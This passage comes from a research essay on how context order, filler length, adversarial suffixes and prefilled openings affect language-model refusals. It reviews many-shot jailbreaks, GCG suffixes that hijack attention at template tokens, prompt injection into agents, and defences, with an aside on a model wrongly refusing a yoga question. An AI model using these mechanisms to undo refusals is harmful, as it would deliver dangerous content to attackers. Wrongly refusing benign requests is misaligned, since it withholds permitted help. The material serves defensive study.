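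Let b be the correct Bayesian forecast, q the model's forecast for one particular order, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all the orders. Chlon and colleagues prove that

average of KL(b ‖ q) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The last term, J, is the added loss from relying on a single order. It is never negative, and it is zero when every order gives the same forecast. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 50%, and the model says 40% when it reads the tosses in one order and 60% when it reads them in the other. Its average forecast is right, so the first term on the right is zero. A forecast from either order alone is still about 0.03 bits worse than the correct one, and J accounts for all of that difference. This model is Bayesian in expectation, in the sense of the paper's title, although neither of its actual forecasts is correct.

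The measured losses are mostly small. After 256 random symbols of two kinds, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts scored 0.020 bits worse than the ideal ones, and the 14-billion-parameter version's scored 0.011 bits worse. Before scoring, the researchers mixed a little uniform probability into the forecasts to rule out zeros. When there were few examples, the forecasts were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, which give zero probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet. On a general knowledge test, the researchers put the same eight worked examples in 16 different orders, and the probability of the right answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points. Of the 359 questions that the forecast averaged across orders got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order.

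In a test of factual question answering with retrieved documents, the penalty for using a single document order was about ten times as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama 3.1 8B, so this penalty can differ greatly between models of similar size.

This is a good answer for someone who wants accurate forecasts, but it is less reassuring to a safety engineer. Each user sees only one order, and an attacker who controls the order can try several and use the one that gives the worst result. Log loss is also insensitive to changes in the probability of rare events. Suppose the correct rate of some behaviour is 2%, and the model's rate is 0.1% in one order and 3.9% in another. The average excess log loss is 0.034 bits, about the same as for the coin, but the odds differ by a factor of 40 between the two orders, compared with 2.25 for the coin.

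### Why the first and last places count for more

Models tend to make better use of material at the beginning of a prompt (primacy) and at the end (recency) than material in the middle. Several features of transformers contribute to these effects.

One source of primacy is causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, and in each layer every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token holds 25% from each of the four. After two layers, 52% of what it holds comes from the first token, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from itself. The first token gains even though attention is spread equally, because its information also arrives through the second and third. Real networks also carry each token's own information forward from layer to layer, which weakens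 the effect.

Positional encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence, can favour text near the end of the prompt. One scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance from the current one. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a token 100 places back keeps 37% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the current token, and one 500 places back keeps less than 1%. Many current models use rotary encoding, in which distance affects the score less directly. Training probably adds to recency, since in ordinary text the last few words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

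Chlon and colleagues attribute order sensitivity to the positional encoding alone. They trained small transformers on coin tosses with four different encodings and with none, and without an encoding the forecasts didn't vary with order. But that network pooled its tokens in a way that discarded their order, so its forecasts couldn't have varied. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of causal masking in an ordinary language model.

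Transformers also give the first few tokens a large share of attention, even when the first token only marks the start of the text. A common explanation for these "attention sinks" is that an attention head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the context is relevant to that head. A token can therefore receive a lot of attention without contributing much to the answer.

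*Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for whole documents. In ten models, the first and last documents in a list received more attention than those in the middle. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the punctuation, capitals and document labels, which suggests that it depends on the model recognising where the list begins and ends. They also gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the relevant documents got the most attention. But changing the order changes more than attention, so this experiment can't show that attention caused the difference. Gupta and colleagues also found no link between attention and forecast quality in their coin-toss tests.

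Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by estimating how much each position contributes to the prediction itself. They slid a ten-word window along a text so that every word occupied every position. They then traced the contributions layer by layer in four older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. In the early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30 to 40% of the total. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer almost all of that share came from the last word. Primacy was strongest in the early layers and faded in later ones.

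The profiles hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the words (the correlations were above 0.99), so the models distributed importance in much the same way whether or not the text made sense. This result supports only limited conclusions, because the profiles are averages over many words, which removes most of the influence of any particular word. The models also had to predict the next word of a short passage, where the last word should usually get the most weight.

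### What happens as the context fills up

Early studies found that models overlooked facts in the middle of a prompt, but some later studies with much longer prompts did not find this. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, reconciled these results by measuring prompt length as a share of each model's context window, the longest text it accepts. They put a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6 and 100% of the window. They asked six open models one question that the passage answered directly and another that required combining statements from it.

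When the input filled up to about half the context window, the models did best with passages at either end. The last position's advantage over the middle grew until the window was half full and then levelled off. Beyond that point, the first position's advantage fell sharply, and for the direct questions the first position became worse than the middle. In a full window, the models tended to do best with a passage at the end and worst with one at the beginning.

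That result is worrying for anyone who puts safety rules at the start of a long conversation, but Veseli and colleagues tested whether models could find facts, not whether they obeyed rules. Post-training may also teach a model to give the developer's opening instructions special weight that it would not give to a passage about who is younger than whom.

The study also suggests where the bias arises. When a model answered the direct question correctly, it got the harder question right 72 to 82% of the time, compared with 35 to 52% when it had failed the direct one. When it had found the fact, the fact's position made much less difference. A defender of the belief-updater picture could argue from this that the models reason well enough about the evidence they find but miss some of it. The reply is plausible, but it makes the picture less useful, because Bayes' rule doesn't predict which parts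 of the context a model will find, and an engineer would need to know that to predict its answer.

### Moving one piece of evidence

The cleanest test for position bias moves one item and holds everything else fixed. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with real results from biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each prompt stated a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity, and listed ten experimental results, one that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. The researchers put the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth, kept the others in the same order, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They did this for 768 hypotheses.

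The reported differences are in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The invented shuffle that raised compliance from 2 to 20% is a difference of 10.9 decibans. The table shows how much further the strong result moved each model when it came first than it did, on average, in the three later positions.

| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
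|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | +0.20 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | +0.69 | 1.17 |
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 | 1.26 |

Even the largest of these effects would raise a 2% chance only to 2.5%. For GPT-5.6-sol the interval includes zero, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to the strong result when it came later. Switching on reasoning lowered the effect by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and another model that the team had trained from it.

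The Ibis0 classifier is a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to judge such hypotheses. It made the most accurate forecasts of all the models they tested but also had the largest position bias, so a model's answers can depend on order even when its average accuracy is good.

The averages could hide larger effects that cancel out, if some hypotheses gain from an early position and others from a late one. The test was also easy because the other nine results were neutral, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the strong one. In a separate test, the team paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one. They compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects, averaging over both orders to remove the effect of position. The difference was 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 5.7, but only 0.3 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol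 and 1.6 for Claude Opus 5. At least for the weaker model, conflicting evidence produced a much larger discrepancy than moving a single item did.

The order of sources matters more when they conflict. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models an image or voice recording and a written description that contradicted it. The prompt began with an instruction to answer from the image or recording and ended with the question, and only the order of the two sources changed. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the models followed the image or recording more often when it came after the description, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points.

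One model's rate of answers matching the image rose from 66.9% to 95.0%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 9.4. Another model's rate of answers matching the recording rose by almost as many points, from 20.2% to 47.7%, equivalent to a ratio of 3.6. In log-odds, the first shift is nearly as large as the one from the invented shuffle, and the second is about half as large as the shuffle's, although this experiment was about attachments rather than harmful requests.

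Swapping the order of the sources still changed the models' answers when they were told which source to trust. In the image tests, Li and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to prioritise the image if it disagreed with the written description, and the effect was still between 89 and 145% of its original size. If the models were only treating the later source as a correction of the earlier one, that instruction should have settled the matter. When the description had nothing to do with the question, swapping the sources usually made little difference, which shows that the models weren't simply better at reading a late attachment.

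The position of the instructions mattered too. In an earlier study's layout, the task instructions and a warning about the text moved together with the description. With that layout, one model followed the image 28.6 points less often when the image came last. When the researchers kept the instructions and warning at the beginning, the same model followed the image 9.5 points more often when it came last. An engineer who moves a document and its safety warning together can't tell which move changed the model's behaviour.

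Order can also affect a model's predictions from a series of measurements. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) revealed points on an unknown curve one at a time and asked language models to predict the rest. They compared the models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose final prediction depends only on which points it has been given. The language models could make different final predictions when the same points came in a different order. Their confidence also dipped partway through before recovering, and the dip came later when the least informative points came first. Lei and Cooper deliberately asked for immediate answers, so the results apply to predictions made without written reasoning.

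### Does reasoning remove the bias?

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., October 2026), the broadest recent study, gives a more favourable picture. It compared eight models, from one with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek V4 with 1.6 trillion, on a general knowledge test with four options per question. Each model took the test once with every correct answer at A, once with every correct answer at B, and so on. The study reported the gap between each model's best and worst position.

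| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer after five examples | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model's gap of 56.9 points isn't clear evidence of position bias, because a belief-updater could learn from the worked examples that correct answers tend to appear at certain letters. The other columns don't have this problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and with the built-in thinking mode of DeepSeek V3.2 and V4, accuracy was nearly the same at every position. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are almost immune to position bias.

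They found much the same with a second kind of task, in which only one of 20 documents contained the answer. In English the gap was at most 3.5 points for every model except the smallest, and thinking made accuracy more even across positions. They then examined 65 questions on which thinking had helped DeepSeek V3.2. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 28%. Comparing sources before answering can therefore correct some of the errors that position causes.

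This is strong evidence against treating position bias as a fixed property of transformers, since the thinking models use the same kind of network. It also agrees with the effect of reasoning in Igoe and colleagues' test. But the claim of near-immunity rests on two models from one developer. The bias was also larger in some other languages, where even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3 32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. The measure can also miss position effects, because a model that gets 80% right at every position may be getting different questions right each time.

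Neither this study nor the other position experiments described so far tested refusals. Reasoning helps with a factual question because the model can search for the relevant document and check it against the others. When deciding whether to refuse, the model often has no such document to find and has to judge the request and weigh the possible harm. Reasoning might help there too, by reminding the model of its rules, but results on trivia can't establish that. Many products also skip long reasoning to save time and money, so their users get the more biased mode.

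The closest evidence from safety research is the loose comparison made earlier. Anil and colleagues found that refusals placed before a many-shot attack helped little, while Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal at the end helped a lot. This looks like a recency effect. Anil and colleagues' written warning can't confirm it, because the warning appeared both before and after the attack, and we can't tell from their result which copy made the difference.

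### Can length alone weaken refusals?

Text that favours no hypothesis shouldn't change a belief-updater's view of a request, however much of it is added. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* with open Llama and Qwen models from 2024. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful example answers, ordinary questions and answers, essays or meaningless text, and ended each prompt with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. For some models, especially in the Llama family, harmless or meaningless filler weakened refusals as much as harmful examples did, and sometimes more.

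At the same prompt length, the attack success rate also followed much the same pattern whether the prompt held many short harmful examples or a few long ones. The curves in earlier sections were based on the number of examples. If length is what matters, those curves may reflect the effect of length instead, because adding examples of typical size also makes a prompt longer.

But these experiments don't show that filler alone undoes a refusal, because the main runs also contained a malicious instruction telling the model to take on a role without its usual restrictions. Such an instruction is evidence about what kind of character the model should play. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted even the harmful examples until the prompts approached their maximum length, when the attacks' success rate rose again. Kim and colleagues kept the malicious instruction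 in place when they compared kinds of filler.

But the instruction can't explain the whole result, because it stayed the same while the filler grew. If the filler had a likelihood ratio of 1, the success rate should have stayed flat, but it changed with the filler's length. The most reasonable reading is that length altered how much the instruction or the safety training influenced the reply. The belief-updater picture still fails here, but the result doesn't show that meaningless text can jailbreak a model by itself.

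A defender of the rational-updater picture could answer that the filler wasn't neutral. Hundreds of answered questions suggest an assistant that never refuses, but this evidence is weak when the questions are ordinary, since a careful assistant would answer them too. Pages of nonsense suggest that the conversation isn't normal. That argument is harder to dismiss, but the defender would need to estimate in advance how much more often nonsense precedes compliance than refusal. Otherwise, they could call any filler evidence after seeing its effect.

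The shape of the curves is also a problem for the picture of models as rational belief-updaters. With the malicious instruction and harmful examples, the attack's success rate tended to rise, fall and then rise again as the prompts grew longer. If the model were only adding up evidence that always pointed the same way, the rate would never fall. But part of the drop may occur because models often perform worse in long contexts, and a confused reply to a harmful request counts as a failed attack even if the model didn't try to refuse.

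One comparison partly supports the picture. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant after harmful examples and stayed resistant after harmless ones, as a belief-updater should. The post-trained version resisted the harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Post-training may have taught it to recognise a many-shot attack by its contents without making its refusals robust in long prompts generally. Most of the refusals in its training data may have come in short conversations, though this is a guess. If so, the argument that training produces Bayesian behaviour wouldn't cover long ones, because it applies only to inputs like those in training.

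Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in using varied harmful examples, which conflicts with Anil and colleagues' finding that varied examples transfer better to a new topic than examples on a single one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the source of the examples. They took theirs from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. If developers had used those public datasets in safety training, the models might have learned to discount such examples regardless of topic.

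The two teams also used different measures. Anil and colleagues mostly tracked the log probability of a harmful answer, while Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers. When Kim and colleagues compared the measures on Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful answer became steadily more probable as examples accumulated, but the share of harmful answers stayed near zero over most of the range. So evidence could be adding up smoothly, in line with the Bayesian formulas, without yet changing what the model does. Length might then affect the visible behaviour in some other way.

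The experiments used only 50 requests, so one changed answer moves the success rate by two percentage points, and the AI judge that scored the replies was about 96% accurate. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random orders of the examples, which reduces the noise from order but not from the choice of requests. Differences of a few points between kinds of filler therefore mean little. The broader finding, that harmless filler could do about as much damage as harmful examples, doesn't depend on such small differences, but it applies to a particular set of open models under a malicious instruction.

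## Why can a meaningless string undo a refusal?

In the filler experiments, the prompt still contained a readable instruction to drop all restrictions, which a rational belief-updater could treat as some evidence for complying. Adversarial suffixes provide much less evidence. They are short, mostly unreadable strings that attackers find by automated search and append to a harmful request. The request stays readable and the string contains no reason to grant it, yet a model that would otherwise refuse complies.

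### Could the string be evidence?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the attack widely known. With the paper's suffixes, Vicuna, a small open chat model, produced 99 of the 100 harmful behaviours on a test list. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could only query. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

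Suppose that a string raises a model's compliance with some request from 1% to 60%. The odds ratio is

(60/40) / (1/99) = 148.5

A belief-updater would have to find the string about 150 times more probable in conversations where the assistant complies than in those where it refuses. Nothing in ordinary text suggests such a ratio. If anything, the string should make a belief-updater more likely to refuse, because attackers add gibberish to their requests and ordinary users rarely do.

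The transfer figures also test the belief-updating picture. A likelihood ratio depends on how people produce text, so models trained on much the same text should assign a string roughly the same ratio. The gap between 84% and 2.1% suggests instead that the strings exploited details of particular networks. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. But the models may have assigned the same ratio and had different priors. A ratio of 500 would take one model from 1% to 83% and another from 0.004% to 2%. That is possible, since Claude never produced some of these behaviours without a suffix. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers looked inside the networks.

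### The path the attack depends on

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. They combined about 1,200 suffixes, each found for a single harmful request, with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes overcame the model's refusal on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest did so on 20 to 60%.

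In these prompts, the request comes first, followed by the suffix, the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and then the reply. Each token is processed without access to later ones, so the suffix can affect how the network processes the template tokens and the reply, but not the request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to find out which of those tokens mattered. Attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, so blocking it between two groups of tokens cuts the direct path between them. The researchers did this for 1,000 successful attacks by setting the attention scores on a path to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the attention weights zero. Cutting the path from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while cutting the direct path from the suffix to the opening words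 of the reply made them fail only occasionally.

Knockout shows that the attack depends on this path, and activation patching tests whether the path is enough. Researchers run a network on two prompts, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second then behaves like the first. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request once with a string that failed and once with a string that worked. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Extending the copy a few tokens into the reply made slightly more of them succeed.

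The copied outputs contain everything the template tokens drew from the prompt, including the request, so patching doesn't isolate the suffix's contribution. But together, the two experiments place the decisive step in a few tokens, before the model starts generating its response.

### How the suffix crowds out the request

Because attention weights are a poor guide to influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what each part of the prompt contributes to those tokens. At each layer, the attention output at a token is a vector (a list of numbers), and it is the sum of one vector from each token so far. Each of these is a transformed version of that token's content, multiplied by its attention weight. Let Y be the total at the last template token, and let y be the part that comes from some group of tokens, such as the suffix. Then

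dominance of the group = (y · Y) / (Y · Y)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The scores of all the groups add up to 1. For example, if the request contributes (1, 2) and the suffix contributes (3, −2), the total is (4, 0). The request's dominance is 4/16, or 25%, and the suffix's is 12/16, or 75%. The suffix has also cancelled the second number, so that part of the request's contribution has disappeared from the output.

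For one harmful request that the researchers followed layer by layer, the request's dominance began to fade in the early layers, and the suffix took over in the later ones. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the output. They then compared adversarial suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant facts
- instructions about style
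- demands for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- plain-language demands to comply

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of the adversarial suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other texts. The request's dominance was far lower when a suffix succeeded.

The most telling comparison is with the last item on the list, a plain demand to comply. Such a demand tells the model what the user wants, and handwritten jailbreaks of this kind sometimes work. Some adversarial suffixes contain a few recognisable words, which may carry a little evidence, but hardly more than a clear sentence does. The suffixes still had more influence on the tokens that decide how the reply begins.

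Strings that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The relation persisted among prompts the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. Dominance measures only how much a string contributes, and Ben-Tov and colleagues left it to later work to explain what that contribution does.

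### What the string looks like from inside

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *From Stories to Features*. They derived activation directions for 1,036 pairs of safety-related concepts from pairs of stories that differed in one concept, such as honesty or deception. They then compared the activations at the last template token with and without a suffix. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher.

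Steering Qwen3 8B against these shifts lowered the average harmfulness of its replies from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along random directions lowered it to 0.377, so about a third of the drop could come from disturbing the network in any direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions hardly changed it. Steering did not make either model refuse more harmless requests.

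These results give the defender a better argument than the text of the strings does. The defender can say that the network may mistake the string for a coded request, or for a sign that this assistant complies, and reason normally from that mistake. However, the shifts appear at the same token where the suffix has crowded out the request, so the crowding could have caused them. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that activity along a direction may come from a related concept and doesn't identify a mechanism. As with the filler, the defender would need to estimate the string's likelihood ratio before seeing its effect.

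### Other models and newer ones

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the knockout, the patching and the comparison of added texts on Gemma 2 2B, and repeated less of this work on other models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B they again found that more widely effective strings had higher dominance, with a correlation of 0.62. They also tested a defence on that model and on Llama 3.1 8B.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, provide independent support from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the attention that a harmful request receives during an attack as a fraction of what it receives alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search, when the suffix was still ineffective, to about 0.3 at the end. Adding text alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the loss. But they found the same fall in attacks made of readable text, including many-shot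 attacks, so a loss of attention doesn't show whether an input carries evidence. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, report that when the string isn't at the end of the prompt, attention in most layers can stay on the request even though the attack succeeds. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces the failure to a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, suppressing those heads was enough to make attacks succeed.

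*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks succeed less often on larger models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Meaningless strings hijacked Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in 24.1% of attempts, but attacks found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Hijacking an agent is a different task from undoing a refusal, so these results are only loosely comparable with the 84% figure from 2023. Large models may also be vulnerable to other strings, even if those found on small models don't transfer. Outside researchers can't run knockout on a model whose weights are secret, and no one has published a test of whether the mechanism found in Gemma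 2 2B also operates in the leading models of 2026.

### The "bugs" reply

*The persona selection model* treats the Assistant as a character that the network portrays. It suggests that the string is probably not evidence about the Assistant, but exploits bugs in the network that make it portray the character badly, much as getting a story's author drunk could change a character's behaviour. The paper also gives inference a role. The search looks for strings that make a reply open compliantly, and once it has opened that way, the network infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

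The arithmetic of the second part is plausible, since a few words could overturn a strong prior. Suppose the prior odds of compliance are 1 to 999, and a certain opening begins 90% of compliant replies but only 0.01% of refusals. The likelihood ratio is then 9,000, which makes the posterior probability of compliance about 90%.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that the first words of a reply can strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. They gave harmful requests to base models, which had received no safety training, and started each reply with the first words of an apologetic refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. People who begin by refusing usually go on refusing, and a model trained to predict ordinary text would have learned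 this.

The opening tokens of an answer can also lead a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never answered the harmful requests by itself. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57% of the time.

They explain this by where safety training acts. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

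P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest | harmful opening)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of a harmful opening, while leaving the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening almost unchanged. When researchers compared trained models with their base versions on harmful answers, the predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less later. A model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening in training, so training seldom corrects what would come after one. The general argument for Bayesian behaviour has the same gap, because it relies on training to correct the model's predictions, and this seldom happens after openings that are rare in training.

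Newer models share the weakness to some degree. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

### Does the opening carry the rest?

If a suffix works only by producing a compliant opening, it should have no further effect when the opening is already supplied. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by repeating the knockout with a compliant opening in place. For most suffixes, cutting the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. When they forced the reply to begin with only one word of agreement, cutting the path made nearly all the attacks fail.

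So the suffix keeps affecting the reply after the reply has begun, probably because later tokens still draw on the altered template tokens. Knockout in every layer is crude and could disturb the network in other ways, but cutting the suffix's other paths weakened the attacks less. A minority of attacks survived the knockout, and in those the opening of the reply may have been enough to undo the refusal.

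Models also sometimes agree and then refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues saw this often enough to make such replies a separate category of failed attack. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, counting compliant openings greatly overstated attack success compared with having GPT-4o judge the whole reply. If models so often abandon a compliant opening, any inference they draw from it can't be automatic.

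A training experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They further fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through, along with ordinary harmless dialogues. In terms of evidence, the examples teach the model that a compliant opening is a weaker sign that the rest of the answer will comply.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
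|---|---|---|
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, first set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial suffixes, second set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training reduced helpfulness slightly, with the model's win rate on one test falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It nearly eliminated the effect of supplied openings, but suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time. If suffixes worked only by changing the opening of the reply, the success rates of both attacks should have fallen by similar amounts. The comparison isn't exact, because a suffix may produce openings unlike those the researchers supplied. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method that extends the effect of training further into the reply. Compared with standard preference training, it suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly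 in total, and the resulting models resisted supplied openings better.

Under this reply, inference from the opening still describes a good part of what happens in later tokens, and it helps explain why training on interrupted answers works. But if the reply is right, engineers can't use the belief-updating picture to predict which strings are dangerous. A bug has no likelihood ratio, so they can't calculate how many such strings exist, how short they can be or how much counter-evidence would offset one. Researchers could use dominance as an independent mark of a bug, since they can measure it before the model writes anything, but measuring it means examining the network rather than asking what the string implies about the Assistant.

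### Defences that ignore what the string means

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that needs no further training. Among the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, it reduces the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. It does this to every prompt, so it doesn't have to detect attacks. They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence.

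| Model | Attack success with the defence | Loss in helpfulness win rate | Loss on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.3% | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.3% | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |

The defence more than halved attack success in every model, though it was weakest in the largest of the three. Attackers had found the strings in the prompts without the defence in place, so the figures may overstate its effect.

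Hu and colleagues changed the attention weights differently, by dividing the scores by a number below one before turning them into weights. This concentrates attention on the tokens that already have the most. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, and dividing the scores by 0.5 changes the weights to 88% and 12%. The added attention could go to the suffix instead of the request, but Hu and colleagues argue that this would also spoil the attack, because the model would lose track of the request. In their tests on four models, the method resisted several kinds of jailbreak while largely preserving the quality of ordinary answers.

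Zhang and colleagues' system periodically inserts a fresh copy of the template tokens that open the assistant's turn into a reply, then checks whether the model now refuses. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It probably works because safety training mostly teaches models to refuse immediately after those tokens, and at the fresh copy the model can take into account the harmful text it has already written. Another version applies a simple classifier to the network's activations at the inserted tokens. It reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack, including suffixes, to below 3%, with almost no extra refusals of harmless requests.

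Thinking of the model as a belief-updater would not have led an engineer to any of these changes to attention, because on that view the remedy for bad evidence is better evidence, such as a warning or an example of a refusal. The choice of remedy also depends on access to the network's internals. Rescaling attention and reading activations both require it, so a company that rents a model through an online service would have to rely on its provider for them.

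## Does a model that complies believe the request is harmless?

Most jailbreaks that people write by hand are ordinary sentences that, unlike an adversarial suffix, seem to give the model reasons to comply. If a model treats its context as evidence, such a jailbreak should work by changing what the model infers about the request, the user or its own role. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, sorts the steps that lead models to comply into similar categories. In some steps the model redescribes the task as harmless, while in others it takes a charitable view of the user or adopts an identity that would give the answer.

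On a rival account, the model still registers that the request is harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse. Evidence that a model still registers harm rules out only the explanation that the jailbreak made the request look harmless. A model could recognise a request as harmful and infer that its current character answers such requests, much as an actor can play a poisoner while knowing that poison kills. That inference would be ordinary belief-updating about the role.

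### Probes and the refusal direction

To find out what a model registers, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at one token. If h is the list of activations, the probe's output is

P(refusal | h) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Researchers choose the weights w and the offset b to fit labelled examples, such as prompts the model did or didn't refuse. With w = (2, −1), b = 0 and h = (1.5, 1), the sum w·h is 2 and the probability is 88%. As in the flight experiment, information a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does.

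To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) contrasted a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, as in the earlier persona-steering experiments, and called the difference the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

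Erasing the direction worked less well in later experiments. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the method was less reliable in four reasoning models and typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Refusal in those models seems to be more entangled with their other abilities.

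### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The added direction may have made the model see yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then supply a reason. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing harmful requests, which the model usually refused, with harmless ones, which it usually answered, so their method can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

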